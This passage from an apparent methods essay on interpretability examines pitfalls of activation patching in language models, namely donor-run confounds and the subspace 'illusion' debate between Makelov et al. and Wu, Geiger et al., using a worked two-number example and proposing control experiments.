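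This concern applies to their results, because they recorded the donor state while the model answered the same question about the other country, and inserted it in all layers of the language decoder. One test partly addresses it by using the same set of directions to change Ireland into Tunisia for several questions. The capital changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND", and four of the six answers changed as predicted. But each question had its own donor run, which could have supplied the answer to that question. Recording Tunisia's state once, during an unrelated question, and inserting it only in layers before the answer appears would largely remove this possibility. Gurnee and colleagues' swap has an advantage here, because it rearranges values within one run instead of taking them from a donor.

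Replacing only a subspace of a representation creates a different problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can change the answer as predicted by activating a dormant route, even though the network does not use the patched representation in ordinary runs.

Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose a layer's vector is (c, d). The value c is 1 for Lennon and −1 for Springsteen, but no later layer reads it, so it is a by-product. Later layers do read d, and a value of −1 would make them output "Patti Scialfa". In ordinary runs, however, d is always 0, and the answer comes from elsewhere. The experimenter replaces the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

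1. The Lennon vector is (1, 0) and the Springsteen vector is (−1, 0), so they differ by (−2, 0).
2. The part of this difference that lies along v is (−1, −1).
3. Adding it to the Lennon vector gives (0, −1).

The network now outputs "Patti Scialfa", as predicted for a mediator. But replacing the whole vector would give (−1, 0), which leaves d at 0 and so has no effect. The diagonal direction combines a value that tracks the performer with one that affects the answer, so patching it connects two values that are otherwise separate in the network. A procedure that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output could easily find it. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in indirect object identification and factual recall.

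Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also satisfy it. They attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The two-number example holds however this dispute is resolved, because it shows that patching a representation can change the answer as predicted even in a network where that representation is a by-product.

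Comparing the partial replacement with replacing the whole vector at the same layer and position would expose the problem in this example. Huang and Wang's results pass a version of this check, since replacing the entire state redirected every answer. But that state also contained each answer, so replacing it would probably have redirected them anyway. For recalled facts, a fairer comparison would use a whole vector from a layer where the performer is decodable and the spouse is not. The experimenter could also choose directions using some performers and relations, then test them on others. A direction that encodes the performer should also change the answer to "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is" from "Liverpool" to "Long Branch", whereas a dormant route that happens to make "Patti Scialfa" more likely should not.
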